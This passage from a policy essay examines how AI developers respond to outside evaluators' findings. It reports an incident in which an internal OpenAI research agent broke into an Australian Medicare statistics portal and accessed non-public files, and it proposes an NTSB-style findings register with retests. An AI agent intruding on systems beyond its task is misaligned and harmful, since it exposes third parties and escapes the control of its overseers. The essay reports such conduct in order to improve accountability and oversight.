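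The study's main limit is that a missing public record does not prove inaction. A developer may repair a safeguard quietly because a description of the repair would help attackers. It may fix dozens of problems in one round of training and be unable to say which outside report prompted which change. It may also have withdrawn the model before replying. Developers had less than four months to respond to findings from August 2026 before the study appeared. The share of findings that developers ignored could therefore be much lower than 86%, but public documents cannot show how much lower.

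The count of 25 findings with an adequate public response may also overstate how many problems developers have solved, because a company can document a mitigation that doesn't work.

Even if developers quietly fixed most of the 154, the lack of a record would matter for accountability. A customer choosing a model cannot tell a company that repaired a fault from one that never opened the report. The careful company gets no credit, so it has less reason to make further repairs. The evaluator doesn't know whether to keep warning people. If a later version of the model loses the repair, outsiders have no reason to look for the old fault, because they never knew anyone had fixed it.

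Policymakers took up fewer than one in five of the adverse findings, and almost never in a binding way. Casper and his co-authors compared evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that AI needs similar formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up.

### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

Sometimes a developer finds a problem that an outsider has to repair. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent was internal, lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and had the task of researching medical spending. It accessed public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). *OpenAI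 Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patient or client records.

Services Australia learned of the breach in September. In late November, the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to reconstruct how the time was spent.

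| Period | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | At most 54 days | OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing past runs |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI knew but had not told Services Australia |
| 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours | OpenAI's email sat unread |
| 11 to 19 September | About eight days | Services Australia investigated, and word reached the prime minister's office |

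The first delay is the easiest to excuse, because OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and the company might never have found the breach if it had not looked. But its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, and the company then took four more weeks to email an address for cybersecurity tips from the public, which Services Australia's staff checked daily.

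No AI law clearly required OpenAI to warn the portal's owner by a particular date. Australia has no dedicated AI safety legislation yet, and the incident deadlines in American state laws cover reports to state officials, not to the owner of a system abroad. OpenAI volunteered the information and offered Services Australia a briefing and supporting evidence. But because nobody had defined the duty, the company in effect chose when to give the warning, whom to tell and how urgently to treat it.

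The portal's weakness stayed open for the 83 days between the breach and the email because Services Australia did not know about it. Someone with worse intentions might have found it in that time. Once staff had read the email, they were working on repairs by the next business day. If OpenAI had been obliged to notify the agency within 72 hours of documenting the breach, the agency would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did.

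The delay also damaged trust. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*) and told Sam Altman he was disappointed (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). The released messages show government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. The government has since set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and it plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

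The government caused part of the delay. The email took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute. A duty to notify would also have to name someone to receive the warning, or even a prompt one could still end up in a general inbox.

### How aviation keeps track of safety recommendations

Aviation investigators, like AI evaluators, can find a danger but cannot order anyone to remove it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and significant accidents in other kinds of transport. It sends recommendations to whoever is best placed to act. It issued 131 recommendations in 2025, 14 of them urgent, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*.

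*Title 49—Transportation § 1135* of the U.S. Code makes up for some of this weakness by requiring the Secretary of Transportation to reply in writing to each recommendation within 90 days. The Secretary must state whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it, and give a timetable for anything it accepts and detailed reasons for anything it refuses. The NTSB publishes the recommendation and the reply in a free database. For recommendations about airlines, the Secretary must also report to Congress every year and explain any missed deadline.

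The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) issued an order on 28 July that requires each of its agencies to appoint a liaison officer, meet the NTSB at least quarterly, and pass serious disagreements up to the department's leadership. The order also requires a reply to urgent recommendations within 30 days.

The statute binds only the Secretary, but the NTSB asks every recipient, including private companies, to reply within the same periods and to send updates at least once a year. The NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* explains that the NTSB judges whether an action is adequate, including any alternative the recipient proposes, so the recipient can't declare the matter closed.

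The NTSB gives each recommendation a status, defined in its *Safety Recommendations Data Field Descriptions*, that distinguishes cases that look identical in AI. A new recommendation starts as "Open—Await Response". If the recipient disagrees or moves too slowly, the NTSB can mark it "Open—Unacceptable Response" and ask the recipient to reconsider. If the recipient never replies, the NTSB can eventually close the recommendation with a status that records the lack of a reply. It uses "Closed—Reconsidered" when a recipient convinces it that the proposal would not work or would create new problems. AI evaluators would also need this status, since their tests can be faulty. With statuses like these, Casper and his co-authors could have divided their 154 findings into refusals, repairs under way and cases with no reply.

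Tracking recommendations does not guarantee action, however. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The department acted immediately on the urgent recommendations that followed in March. But in July 2026, six months after the final report, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* (2026) called for action on all 50 of the report's recommendations. WTOP's *NTSB chair urges Congress to implement safety recommendations* (2026) quotes her statement that "We are no closer today to addressing many of the serious safety gaps", but also notes that the aviation regulator and the army had agreed to close a helicopter route near the airport. The Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air* reports that agencies eventually adopt most aviation recommendations but never carry out many others, and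 that hundreds remain unresolved for years while officials weigh the costs.

Still, Homendy could name the exact number of recommendations and hold specific agencies to them. Four researchers had to work through 449 reports to make a comparable count for AI.

Two features of the aviation system would need changing for AI. The NTSB monitors each recommendation until it closes, which usually takes several years, according to its *Safety Recommendations*. A developer would have replaced the model several times by then, so AI needs much shorter deadlines, and they must cover the repair as well as the reply. The NTSB's definition of an acceptable action also refers to a response indicating that the recipient has completed the work, but doesn't mention a retest. AI evaluators can rerun the test on the repaired model, which may take only days.

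### A findings register

A register for AI findings could borrow the NTSB's deadlines and statuses and add the retest. The right-hand column continues the invented example of the leaky safeguards.

| Field | What it should contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | The result, the model version and the location of the evidence | Safeguards on version 4.1 let through 5 of 100 dangerous requests |
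| Owner | A named person with the authority to act | The developer's head of safeguards |
| Due date | Separate dates for the reply and the repair | Reply by 15 March, repair by 15 April |
| Decision with reasons | Accept, accept in part or refuse, and why | Accept, because the requests concern a danger covered by the safety framework |
| Repair | What changed, when and in which version | Retrained classifier, released with version 4.2 on 10 April |
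| Retest | Who ran it, on which version, with how many new trials, and the result | The evaluator sent 300 new requests to version 4.2, and none got through |
| Closing party | Who accepted the repair, and when | The evaluator, on 20 April |

After 300 independent trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%, well below the original 5%. If the evaluator had sent only 20 requests, readers would also see that in the register and could discount the result.

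The owner need not work for the developer. In the Medicare case, OpenAI would have owned the task of controlling its agent, and Services Australia would have owned the task of repairing the portal. Each task would have its own entry and due date, and the portal entry should also record when the warning reached a person who could act on it.

Developers will object that a public register would reveal their weaknesses to attackers, so the public version could leave out the method and evidence and show only a reference number, the organisation responsible, the due dates and the status. An auditor could read the full entry. The developer should be free to refuse a recommendation, as the Secretary of Transportation is, provided it gives its reasons and the entry shows the refusal.

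Someone other than the owner should close the entry. The evaluator that made the finding is the natural choice, since it knows what went wrong and has the original test. If that evaluator depends on the developer for future access, a second evaluator or a government institute could close the entry instead. Later training can undo a repair, so whoever closes the entry should keep the test and reopen the entry if a new version fails.
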